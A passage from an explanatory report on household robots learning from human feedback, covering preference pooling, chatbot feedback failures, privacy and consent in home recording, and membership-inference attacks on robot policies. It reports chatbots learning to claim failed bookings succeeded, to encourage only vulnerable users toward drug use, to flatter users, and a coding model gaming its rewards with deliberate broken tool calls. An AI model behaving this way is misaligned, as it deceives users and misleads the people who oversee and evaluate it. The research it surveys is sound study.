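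*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes robot policies trained on feedback from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The signals were noisy, and the software decoded some people's signals poorly. Even so, for several participants, the policies did about as well late in training as policies trained with a detailed hand-built reward. A weak signal can therefore be enough to train a robot when its errors aren't all in the same direction.

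Robots in a fleet are likely to make similar errors because they share a policy. If the policy is bad at carrying soup, it will be bad at it in every house. If the pattern in Wang and colleagues' Yale experiment holds at home, people in all those houses will give up correcting it. Adding more robots would then produce more data that lacks the same corrections.

Bad habits are shared errors too. If most households put knives in the dishwasher point-up, a policy that imitates them will do the same, and more reliably as the data grow. Abuse causes another problem. If some children kick a robot in the hallway until it backs away, the recorded data will look much the same as if an adult had pushed it off a wet floor, because in both cases a person pushes and the robot yields. A learner that treats every push as a correction will train the fleet to give way to whoever pushes hardest.

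### Sixty households against forty

Pooling can also fail when nobody makes an error. Imagine 100 households with a robot that can tidy bedrooms. If it enters bedrooms unasked, 60 households gain 1 unit of welfare each, because they come home to made beds. The other 40 lose 5 each, perhaps because someone sleeps by day or a teenager has no other private place. If the company asks them to choose, they favour entering by 60 to 40. But the total change in welfare is 60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140, or −1.4 per household. (The sum treats a unit in one household as equal to a unit in another, which is a contested assumption.)

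The standary way to learn from choices, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, gives each option a score s and assumes that people choose a over b with probability exp(s_a) / [exp(s_a) + exp(s_b)]. For a 60–40 split, the best fit scores entering higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The calculation leaves out the 5 units that each of the 40 households loses. If each lost only half a unit, entering would raise average welfare by 0.4, but the choices and the scores would be the same.

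Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't in the learner's input, such as whether a household minds the robot in its bedrooms. With hidden context, no method that turns comparisons into one fixed set of scores can always rank the options by average welfare, even with unlimited comparisons. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which harms each poorer student much more than it helps each richer one.

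They also work out what the standard method does instead. It ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ_b p(a, b)

Here |A| is the number of options and p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, with ½ for an option against itself. The majority wins when there are two options, but adding a third can change the outcome. Suppose the robot can also knock and ask. The 60 households rank entering first, then asking, then staying out, while the other 40 rank asking first, then staying out, then entering. Asking now has a Borda count of (0.4 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.63, entering has 0.57 and staying out has 0.30. The policy learns to knock, though 60% of households would rather it went straight in. Whoever chooses which behaviours to compare therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

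Households can also gain by exaggerating under this rule. Suppose the 60 households complain whenever the robot knocks, as if they would rather it stayed out altogether. The count for asking falls to 0.43, the count for entering stays at 0.57, and the robot goes back to walking in. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who give feedback can have this incentive to misreport. Households can do this without hacking anything, and they may feel that they are only making themselves clear. Deliberate poisoning of the training data is a separate problem.

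The second premise does hold in some cases. They also prove that the learned order matches the order of average welfare if hidden differences shift every option's value by independent random amounts from the same distribution and a mild technical condition holds. That may be roughly true of two ways to fold a towel, but it isn't true of bedrooms, where nearly all of the hidden difference concerns one option.

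An alternative is to ask people how much they care and fit the average of their answers. Standard regression then recovers average welfare despite hidden context, if people report their feelings accurately. However, a household that wants its way has an incentive to exaggerate, for example by reporting 50 instead of 5.

### What chatbots learned from their users

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, in March 2016. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that two days later the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for Tay's offensive tweets. Microsoft had suspended the account within 16 hours of the launch, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tay (chatbot)*. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users.

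The evidence that Tay learned hatred from the public is thin, though people often cite it as an example. Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated the phrases and added them to its vocabulary. Only adding them to its vocabulary would count as learning. The case does show that a small group with a purpose can supply a large share of the input, so the errors in that input won't cancel out.

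The GPT-4o case is better documented, and the users involved meant no harm. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

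Before launch, automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, which made it easy to discount the warnings of some expert testers that it felt slightly off. The company released it because of the positive signals from users. The ratings were probably one cause among several. OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment and names several changes that may have contributed, including one to the chatbot's memory. For a robot company, the more important lesson is that the trial also measured approval, so it was unlikely to reveal that the chatbot was trying too hard to please.

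At Meta, Han and colleagues measured how this trade-off changes as approval gets more weight. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on an answer, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot whose reward combined helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with a hearts weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more.

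The paper's summary says this came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the results section reports that both scores fell, and that helpfulness fell more at the higher setting. The heart predictor also gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. When the researchers pushed the heart reward too far, the chatbot began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Hearts were associated with a higher chance that a new user was still active in the second week, so they did measure something real, but it was narrower than what people wanted.

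### Robots that change the behaviour they learn from

A robot can change the behaviour it learns from. If it keeps rolling into bedrooms, people will learn to shut their doors. The records will then contain fewer objections, and a learner that counts objections will treat the drop as growing acceptance. The argument for pooling doesn't account for this, because it treats behaviour as evidence of wants that exist independently of the robot.

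Training can also favour such influence directly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began claiming that bookings had succeeded or talking users out of the trip.

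In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, it learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged only them. Training leads to this behaviour because giving everyone the same response, whether good advice or encouragement, loses the approval of one group, while treating the groups differently wins approval from both.

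The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Filtering out conversations judged harmful helped more, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to subtler attempts to put people off booking. In the 2% case, standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

These users were language models with assigned personalities, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't show how often real people would reward such behaviour, but they show that a model can learn it when only a small minority do, and that average scores can look fine while this happens.

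*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a more recent system that learns from real users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its programming model on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of DS dates the post to March 2026. The post reports two measures of progress that don't require users to press a button. The rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose 2.28% in a comparison test, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13%.

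The model exploited gaps in these rewards as well. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers found both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to catch with real users than in simulation, because people who need working code complain. That is plausible for code, but the claim comes from the company that sells the product, and users won't report faults they don't notice.

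### How far the comparison with robots holds

Both of Cursor's problems could easily arise with robots. If a robot maker discards every attempt that ends in an emergency stop, training can favour a policy that triggers the stop whenever a job is going badly. The booking experiment also applies to robots. An owner who is out all day sees a clean kitchen and gives a good rating, whether the robot washed the pan or hid it in a cupboard. In each case, the problem is the difference between what the robot did and what the person rating it can see.

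Other parts apply less well to robots. A policy that only outputs movements can't flatter anyone in words, though it could still do the visible chores first and skip the rest. Physical jobs also leave traces, such as a broken glass or an unfolded shirt, that a company can check without asking for an opinion.

Robots would also collect reactions more slowly than a widely used chatbot. Han and colleagues used data with about 100,000 hearts to predict when people would give them. If people reacted to robots as rarely as they do to Meta's chatbot, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each did 50 jobs a day would collect 50 reactions a day and need about five and a half years to reach 100,000. A robot company would learn people's tastes slowly, and might also be slow to notice that it had learned the wrong ones. OpenAI could judge its update within days because so many people were using it. The rollback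 then took about 24 hours, but restoring a robot's old policy wouldn't repair anything the robot had broken in the meantime.

None of these chatbot studies involved a robot, and the robot studies above each lasted a single session. The same mechanism could operate in any system whose reward depends on people's reactions and whose policy can affect those reactions, but we can still only guess how strong it would be in a fleet of household robots.

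### Remedies and their costs

The most natural fix for the bedroom problem is to condition the policy on the household, replacing π(u | o) with π(u | o, h), where h is what the robot knows about the home. If the policy is right for every home, the 60 households gain their unit, the 40 lose nothing, and average welfare rises by 0.6.

It will misjudge some homes. If it misjudges a share e of households in each group, the average is 0.6 − 2.6e, which falls below zero once e passes 23%. A newly arrived robot knows almost nothing about h, and it has fewer similar homes to learn from when a household has unusual needs. Members of a household may also disagree, as when a parent wants a teenager's room tidied and the teenager doesn't.

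OpenAI promised more personalisation, along with more weight on long-term satisfaction, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update. But in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, knowledge of the user made targeting possible, and they expect models tailored to individual users to make the problem worse. A robot that knows which owner dislikes confrontation could use that knowledge to get away with poor work for that owner. Personalised policies can also leak facts about the household.

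Fixed rules are cruder but more predictable. In the example, a rule that the robot never enters a bedroom unasked yields an average of 0, which is better than −1.4 and better than a personalised policy that is wrong about one home in four. However, 60 households lose the one unit each would have gained, and the rule will keep the robot out even when someone has fallen inside the bedroom.

For this to work, the rule has to govern the robot's movements directly. Meta's safety score was only one term in a sum, so training could accept a lower safety score in exchange for more hearts. The filter in the booking experiment acted only on the training data, and the chatbot learned behaviour that the filter didn't catch. Enforcing a rule while the robot moves avoids both problems, but the robot still has to recognise a bedroom, and somebody has to decide on the rule.

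Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method in between. It learns a range of possible scores for each option, which is wider when people disagree, and then rates the option by the bottom of that range. They tested it on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The standard scoring model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts, and their cautious version did so for 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. A robot trained this way would probably stay out of bedrooms. The setting they used rates options by the lowest 1% of the range, which gives small minorities something close to a veto, because the robot might stay out even if only two households in a hundred objected.

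The last option is to rely less on approval. A company can track results, as Cursor does when it checks whether edits survive. In a home, it could check whether the owner moves the cups after the robot has put them away, though that may only mean that guests are coming. The company can also let testers' doubts block a release even when users are happy, as OpenAI now says it will. A robot can also ask the owner, as Janssens and colleagues recommend where silence is hard to interpret. All of these yield less data and need more staff or more patience from the owner. If the company doesn't account for the owner's time in training, the robot can also learn to ask questions to avoid work, as Cursor's model did.

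## Recording and consent in homes and workplaces

A company has to record people to learn from how they treat robots, and a robot in a home records whoever is there. NEO, a humanoid robot from the American company 1X, depends on such recordings. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) offered it for $20,000, or $499 a month, to fold laundry, tidy shelves and open the door to guests. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee who operates the robot remotely while it learns.

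1X's *NEO Factory* (April 2026) said the first robots off the production line were going to the company's own staff, who test them at home. In November, smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* said some American buyers were still expected to receive their robots before the end of the year, but did not indicate that deliveries had begun. Most of what the public knows about NEO in homes therefore comes from 1X and a few press demonstrations.

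### From the camera to the training set

Suppose an owner books an expert to load the dishwasher. During the session the owner's partner walks through in a bathrobe, a guest talks on the phone, and a letter from a hospital lies on the counter. If the maker keeps the recording and trains on it, it could pass through these stages:

| Stage | Who can see the recording | Who has agreed |
|---|---|---|
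| Cameras and microphones | Nobody yet, only the robot's software | The owner, by switching the robot on |
| Remote operator | One employee, live | The owner, for this session |
| Company servers | Staff with access, and the police if they have a warrant | The owner, through the terms |
| Annotator, who labels what the pictures show | Often a contractor at another firm, perhaps abroad | The owner, if the terms mention it |
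| Training set | Engineers, and anyone who receives a copy | The owner, if training is part of the terms |

Only the owner agrees at any stage, but the most sensitive parts of this recording concern the partner, the guest and whoever received the letter.

NEO's cameras are at about the eye height of an adult. The robot has a powerful onboard computer, which 1X says helps it avoid heavy use of the cloud, but smartmania.cz reports that it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to finish an autonomous task. That data could include images of a guest, though 1X promises not to store it.

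The expert sees the home through a virtual reality headset. They can connect only after the owner has scheduled the session and let them in by voice or phone. Rings around the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected. 1X offers to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark areas that the robot may not enter.

Each protection has a drawback or a gap. Blurring a face leaves a letter readable, as smartmania.cz points out, and a robot that can't enter the bathroom can't clean it. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* notes that the operator also hears through the robot, and blurring does not hide a guest's phone call. 1X describes blurring as a limit on what the operator sees, so a stored copy could still show the face clearly unless the company blurs that too. Blurring everything before training would protect people better, but it would also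 remove the expressions a company would need in order to learn from people's reactions.

### Who can consent?

Valid consent has four parts. It is informed if the person knows who will see the recording and why, and specific if the agreement covers this particular use. It is free if the person can refuse without serious harm, and revocable if they can change their mind later. The people a home robot records differ widely on all four:

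| Person | Informed | Specific | Free | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Yes, if the terms describe the whole path | Only with a separate choice about training | Yes, apart from money already spent | For future recordings |
| Partner | Only if the buyer explains it | Seldom, because the company asks only the buyer | Partly, since refusing may mean a quarrel | Only through the buyer's account |
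| Child | No, if too young to understand | A parent decides | No | Perhaps years later |
| Guest | Only if someone mentions it at the door | No | Partly, since the guest can leave | Hardly, without knowing which company to ask |
| Cleaner | Only if the client explains it | No | Hardly, since refusing may cost the job | Hardly, for the same reason |
| Care patient | Depends on the patient's condition | Someone else may decide | Hardly, since the patient needs the help | Only if someone acts for the patient |

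Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset. Owner approval is the main safeguard against unwanted watching by a 1X employee, but it gives the partner no protection when the owner is the one watching.

Guests may not know that a person is operating a robot remotely. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with visitors at a company event while people remotely controlled some of what they did. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, didn't mention this on stage, according to smartmania.cz. NEO's coloured rings help guests who know what the colour means.

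A cleaner has reason to object to being recorded, because the recording may help train a robot to do the cleaner's job. A care robot may record a patient washing, dressing or being confused. A patient with dementia may agree to being recorded in the morning and be frightened of the camera by the afternoon. A relative can decide for the patient, but may also save money or time by using the robot.

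If everyone is asked for consent, the robot has to recognise any guest who refuses in order to leave them out, usually by storing a description of their face. A company could avoid this by discarding every recording that contains an unfamiliar person, though it would still have to recognise the household. It could also let anyone in the room stop the recording with a spoken command. Both options lose data, and the second works only for people who can speak up.

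### Is sharing data with 1X optional?

Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told the *Wall Street Journal*, "If you buy this product, it is because you're OK with that social contract." He added that 1X can't improve the product without customers' data, according to Gizmodo's *Neo wants to usher in the era of robotics slop*. Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that the first buyers would have to agree to let employees see inside their homes, but BGR reported that buyers could opt out of some data collection.

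These accounts confuse the expert sessions with the use of recordings for training. On training, TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X's FAQ, which tells owners who don't want to help improve NEO that they "can always opt out". A year later, smartmania.cz also reported that the robot works without data sharing and that owners can withdraw permission at any time. Expert sessions are optional too, because the owner has to book them. Without them, though, the first NEOs will do only basic jobs, so an owner who refuses gets much less for the money. Børnich's "social contract" describes what he expects of buyers and isn't a condition of sale.

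The contract documents are much less clear. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) contain no clause about training data. Customers who pre-order also consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers names, payments and cookies on the company's website but doesn't mention recordings from a robot. 1X presents the Terms of Sale only at purchase. Someone who has paid the $200 deposit on these terms has therefore neither agreed to help train NEO nor received a contractual right to refuse.

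The words "opt out" suggest that 1X will use the recordings unless the owner objects. Many owners never change a default setting, so their failure to opt out would be poor evidence of an informed choice. Their answer to a separate question during setup, with no option preselected, would be better evidence.

### The Roomba pictures

In 2020 iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, used development versions of its J7 model to photograph the homes of testers and employees so that it could train software to recognise obstacles. In Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*, the reporter Eileen Guo says the images went from the testers' homes to iRobot's servers, then to service providers such as Scale AI, a San Francisco company that hires gig workers to label data. HotHardware reports that Scale AI received more than two million images from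 iRobot.

Some of the workers, who were in Venezuela, posted pictures to online groups where they talked about their work. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) describes these as private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord. *MIT Technology Review* obtained 15 of the images and broke the story in December 2022. One image showed a woman sitting on the toilet, and another showed a young boy sprawled on the floor. Passages from the original article, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet*, report that a labeller had covered the woman's face with a black circle. Nobody had hidden the identity of anyone else in the pictures.

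iRobot answered that the pictures came from test units, whose users had signed agreements to send recordings back for training. Both iRobot and Scale AI called the workers' posts a breach of contract. The testers saw it differently. In MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), one of them calls the leak "a violation of trust" and asks who is accountable.

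These testers had given far more explicit consent than most customers would. They had signed an agreement that covered training a vacuum cleaner, but that isn't the same as agreeing to let a stranger look at them in the bathroom. The boy couldn't have given valid consent to either. Once the pictures were in a chat group, nobody could meaningfully withdraw their consent.

The 15 known pictures are about one in 130,000 of those that Scale AI received. The true number of leaked pictures may be higher, but even a very low rate of leaks can do serious harm when the pictures are this intimate. Checking the machine's own security wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the pictures leaked from people whose job was to look at them. In 2022, Mozilla paid a security firm to examine another Roomba, the i3, and the firm found no issues, according to Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*.

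NEO protects privacy better than these vacuums in one respect. Its experts are 1X employees in the United States, so the company knows who is looking and can dismiss someone who takes a screenshot. But the expert sees from adult height and can hear, and 1X doesn't tell customers in its pre-order terms or privacy policy who labels the stored recordings. Vacuum companies have been secretive too. When *MIT Technology Review* asked about their training data, Ecovacs called the source "confidential", and LG and Bosch didn't respond.

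### Recording as a job

A company can also pay people to record themselves. The American firm Micro1 reported in April 2026 that about 4,000 contributors in 71 countries were supplying more than 160,000 hours of recorded chores a month, or about 40 hours each. In China, robot training centres employ workers who repeatedly steer robots through the same movements so that a policy can learn from the recordings.

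Paid contributors know that the camera is on and roughly what it is for, so their consent is more informed than a guest's. How freely they give it depends on how badly they need the money. It is also hard to revoke, because the buyer may already have copied the recording into several training sets. Paying contributors also doesn't secure consent from the people around them. If each of Micro1's contributors lived with two others, about 8,000 people who had signed nothing could be recorded.

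Training centres largely avoid that problem because the people in the room are there to work. However, the centres lack much of what makes home data useful, such as clutter that nobody arranged and children who get in the way.

Ordinary employees can end up in the data as well. The robots in 1X's factory in Hayward, California, collect data while they learn to stock parts for assembly technicians, and 1X plans to give them security work too. Technicians could then find it hard to tell whether a robot is learning to carry parts or watching for theft. The first NEOs also went into employees' homes. An employee might worry that turning one down would seem disloyal. If the employee accepted, the robot would also record family members who don't work for 1X.

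### A cleaner sees the home too

Robot makers have a good argument for collecting data in homes, because every home has different objects in different places, and people keep moving them. Moving the camera even slightly made the door-opening policy of Yahya and colleagues less reliable. A robot that has learned only in test halls will make more mistakes in real kitchens, and some of those mistakes will hurt people. Leaving all children out of the data protects their privacy but may make the robot worse at avoiding toddlers.

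People already let strangers into their homes. A human cleaner sees the medicine in the cabinet and the letters on the table, and nobody asks guests to sign a form first. A robot's operator who appears by appointment, with faces blurred and bedrooms closed off, may well see less than a cleaner does.

This comparison is fair for a live session that nobody records, but much weaker for a recording, which can be copied, searched and watched by people who were never in the house. 1X hopes to build 10,000 robots in a year. If each sent in one hour of recordings a day, the company would receive 3.65 million hours a year. One full-time cleaner would need about 2,000 years to see as much. The hospital letter also stays readable for as long as someone keeps the recording, even after a cleaner's memory of it would have faded.

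A company can also use a recording for purposes nobody foresaw when the robot made it. 1X promises not to sell data from NEO or build profiles of its owners. But its website privacy policy allows it to transfer personal information in a merger or bankruptcy. A similar clause for robot recordings would let 1X transfer them to a buyer the household never chose. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, warned TechRadar that police or courts may demand data a household believed was private, and that nobody can fully undo a model's training on that data.

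How much home data a company needs is also open to dispute. In January 2026, 1X introduced a model that learns largely from internet videos. It generates a short video of a task, then turns that video into movements. In demonstrations, NEO used it to iron a shirt and water plants, but it had trouble with pouring and needed 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement. Internet video may therefore reduce the need for recordings from customers' homes without replacing them. A company could still ask for volunteers and pay them, since training requires recordings from a variety of homes but not from every customer's. But volunteers may have tidier or less private lives than other people, and the robot would then work best for households like theirs.

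### Europe and the household exemption

1X plans to sell NEO outside the United States from 2027. In the European Union, the company would have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to recordings of identifiable people. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count, so a setting that shares data until the owner objects wouldn't amount to consent.

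The GDPR doesn't apply to people's purely personal or household activities, so a family that keeps its robot's recordings for itself has no duties to its guests under this law. In the Ryneš case of 2014, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath. A robot that opens the front door also films the street, but only for a moment, so it is less certain whether the exemption applies.

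The exemption doesn't cover the company. Once 1X used a guest's image for its own training, it would need a legal basis. This could be consent, or the company's "legitimate interests" if it needs the data for them and the rights of the people recorded, especially children, don't outweigh them. The guest would be entitled to information about the recording and could object to its use, though both rights are hard to use without knowing that the recording exists.

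Health data, which a robot in a patient's bedroom might record, has stronger protection than other personal data. A company can't rely on legitimate interests alone to use it and needs an additional ground, such as explicit consent. European regulators also doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's requests, because they depend on the employer for their income.

### Gaps in American law

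The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. TechRadar counted 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025. Most of these laws let people object to certain uses of their data, and require companies to ask permission first only for sensitive data. Most also exclude people acting as employees, so a cleaner may have fewer rights over a recording than the client who owns the robot.

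Narrower laws fill some of the gaps. Illinois requires companies to get written permission before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, which protects guests as well as owners. Sony didn't sell its Aibo robot dog there because the dog recognised family members' faces. The Illinois law may not cover a robot that films faces without measuring them. California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents, which could apply to what NEO's microphones pick up. Federal law requires parents' permission before online services aimed at children under 13 collect their data, but a robot sold to adults for housework may not count as such a service.

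Public promises also carry some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. If 1X trained on the recordings of owners who had opted out, its published answer could be evidence against it, even if the contract made no such promise. This would help owners more than guests, because 1X has promised guests much less.

### China's planned standard

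China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua. Under the proposal, companies would need informed consent to handle data, and robots would have to switch on safeguards automatically in private settings. The standard would require encryption for biometric data and set time limits for deleting data. Each robot would also carry a unique identifier that nobody can alter, which could help trace a leaked recording to the machine that made it.

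None of this is binding yet. The ministry opened the proposal for comment from 3 to 9 December 2026, and unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) notes that it was asking only whether to start work on the standard. The standard is one of nine planned for humanoid robots. According to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), the ministry allows 18 months to develop each one, so the rules may not be ready until mid-2028.

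The reported rules protect users better than bystanders. As unwire.hk describes them, companies must inform users and get their authorisation, but this requirement doesn't extend to bystanders such as guests and cleaners. Automatic safeguards could help bystanders, depending on what the final text counts as a private setting. If the term covers only bathrooms and bedrooms, a phone call in the kitchen gets no extra protection.

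The proposal would also require a robot to keep telling people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on, and would bar its maker from designing it to make users emotionally dependent. Users would be able to turn off its emotional mode with one touch. But the reported requirements don't include a warning when a human operator is looking through the robot's cameras, and at those times its announcements that it is a robot could mislead people.

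When an owner throws a robot away, all data on it would also have to be erased beyond recovery. But a robot in a shared learning loop may have been uploading its recordings for years by then, and erasing the robot wouldn't delete those copies. For their deletion, the household would depend on the time limits, which the ministry has yet to set.

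## What a trained policy keeps of people's data, and whether it can be removed

Suppose the household with the hospital letter on its counter asks the company to delete its recordings, and the company does. The cloud learner may already have trained on them for months, and deleting them doesn't change the policy's parameters. Traces of the household's data can remain in three ways.

The policy may have memorised part of a recording, so that someone could reconstruct that part from the parameters or the policy's output. It may reveal membership, meaning that someone who already has a copy of a recording can tell that the cloud learner trained on it. The robot's behaviour may also reveal a trait of a person, for example that somebody in the house uses a wheelchair, without identifying any recording.

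A policy can reveal a person's traits without memorising any pictures. The fact that someone's data was used in training can also reveal a trait. If a company trained a care policy only in the homes of people with dementia, anyone who can show that a home is in the training data learns that someone there has dementia.

The evidence for memorisation comes from the kind of model that VLAs build on. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) reconstructed private training images from models that take in pictures and text but don't control robots, with an attack accuracy of 61% by human evaluation. In *SoK*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 96 papers, up to June 2026, on the security and privacy of robots built on large pretrained models. Their list of representative privacy studies includes none that reconstructs a training picture from a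 finished robot policy. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular example was in the training data, is much better documented.

### Telling whether a policy trained on a recording

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested three VLAs: the publicly available OpenVLA and two models from Physical Intelligence. They used LIBERO, a group of simulated benchmarks for robot arms. For each of four benchmarks, they trained the models on half of the trajectories (between 190 and 226), held back the other half, and then tried to tell the two halves apart.

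Their simplest attack needs no access to the model's insides. The attacker has a candidate record of one moment, with the camera image, the instruction and the recorded action a. The attacker gives the policy the image and instruction, observes the action â that it outputs, and computes a score:

s = −‖â − a‖₁

An attacker can test whether a demonstration was in a policy's training data by scoring how closely the policy's action matches the demonstrator's. The score is the sum of the differences between the two actions, with a minus sign, so a closer match scores higher. People can reach for a bowl in many ways, so a policy that reproduces one demonstrator's movement almost exactly has probably trained on it. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the demonstration was in the training data.

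On OpenVLA, this attack identified about 70% of the single moments used in training, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. When Peng and colleagues averaged the score over a whole trajectory, they could separate the training data from the rest almost perfectly.

Another attack doesn't need the recorded actions. It measures how smoothly the policy's output changes from one image of the trajectory to the next, because a policy tends to move more steadily through a scene it was trained on. On OpenVLA, this attack identified 92% to 100% of the training trajectories with no false alarms, but on the other two models it was little better than guessing. The test used only 100 held-back trajectories per benchmark, so the true false-alarm rate on OpenVLA could be as high as about 3%.

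These results probably overstate the risk for a large fleet policy. Peng and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, because experiments on the scale of the original training cost too much. OpenVLA's fine-tuning on the first benchmark drew about 3.2 million examples from 216 demonstrations, or nearly 15,000 per demonstration, so the model saw the same moments many times. A policy that sees a recording only a few times among millions of others should reproduce it less exactly. A policy fine-tuned for one household is closer to the study's set-up, since it would also train repeatedly on a small collection.

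The attacker also needs the original images and instruction and a way to feed them to the policy, so someone who only watches a robot can't run this attack. One of the other attacks, which used the model's confidence, fell to about chance level when the researchers replaced the instruction with a generic question.

Even a good attack can be wrong more often than right if few of the candidates were in the training data. Let q be the share of candidate records that the cloud learner trained on. With 70% detection and 1% false alarms, the chance that a positive result is correct is:

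0.70q / [ 0.70q + 0.01(1 − q) ]

If 1 record in 100 was in the training data, an attack that flags 70% of training records and 1% of other records would be right about 41% of the records it flags, since 0.0070 / (0.0070 + 0.0099) is about 0.41. If half the records were in the training data, it would be right about 99% of them. Peng and colleagues tested equal numbers of each, which resembles the second case. In the first case, finding more of the training records would help little, because even an attack that found all of them, with the same 1% rate of false alarms, would be right only about half the time.

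An owner who had opted out of training could use the same attack to test whether the company had trained the policy on the household's recordings anyway, provided the owner had kept copies. If the owner already strongly suspected the company, a positive result would be good evidence. But the owner would need access to the policy, which the company has little reason to give.

Making OpenVLA's actions less exact, by adding noise or rounding them, weakened the attack but sharply lowered task success. The best compromise Peng and colleagues found was to switch off random parts of the network while the policy ran. This cut the chance that a training record scored higher than a held-back one from 92% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%, and the robot still succeeded 67% of the time. Stopping the training early doesn't easily solve the problem either, because after only 1,000 steps the chance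 was already 80% and the robot was less capable than it later became.

### What a personalised robot gives away

A robot that adapts to a household can reveal information about that household to people who have none of the robot's recordings. Gong and colleagues use TidyBot, a tidying robot from 2023, as their example. A language model turns a few examples of where a person puts things into general rules, which the robot applies to other objects. If one rule sends insulin pens to the fridge door, a guest who asks the robot to tidy up could learn that somebody in the house has diabetes.

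TidyBot shows that a robot can store such preferences, but it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen them. Its written rules are easier to find and delete than preferences trained into a policy. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, point out that anyone with access to a policy fine-tuned for one person can run it and see that person's preferences in what it does. Securing the training data doesn't prevent this, because the policy is meant to act on those preferences.

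They propose to lock each person's preferences behind a key, such as a password. At a chosen layer of the network, the robot computes:

z_(i+1) = f( W_i · diag(δ_i) · z_i + b_i )

Here z_i is the list of numbers entering layer i, W_i and b_i are the layer's parameters, and f is a fixed function. A small second network turns the key into δ_i, a list of values between −1 and 1. Multiplying the numbers in z_i by these values shrinks them and reverses the sign of some. Training rewards the personal behaviour for the right key and the ordinary behaviour for wrong keys, including keys that differ by a single bit.

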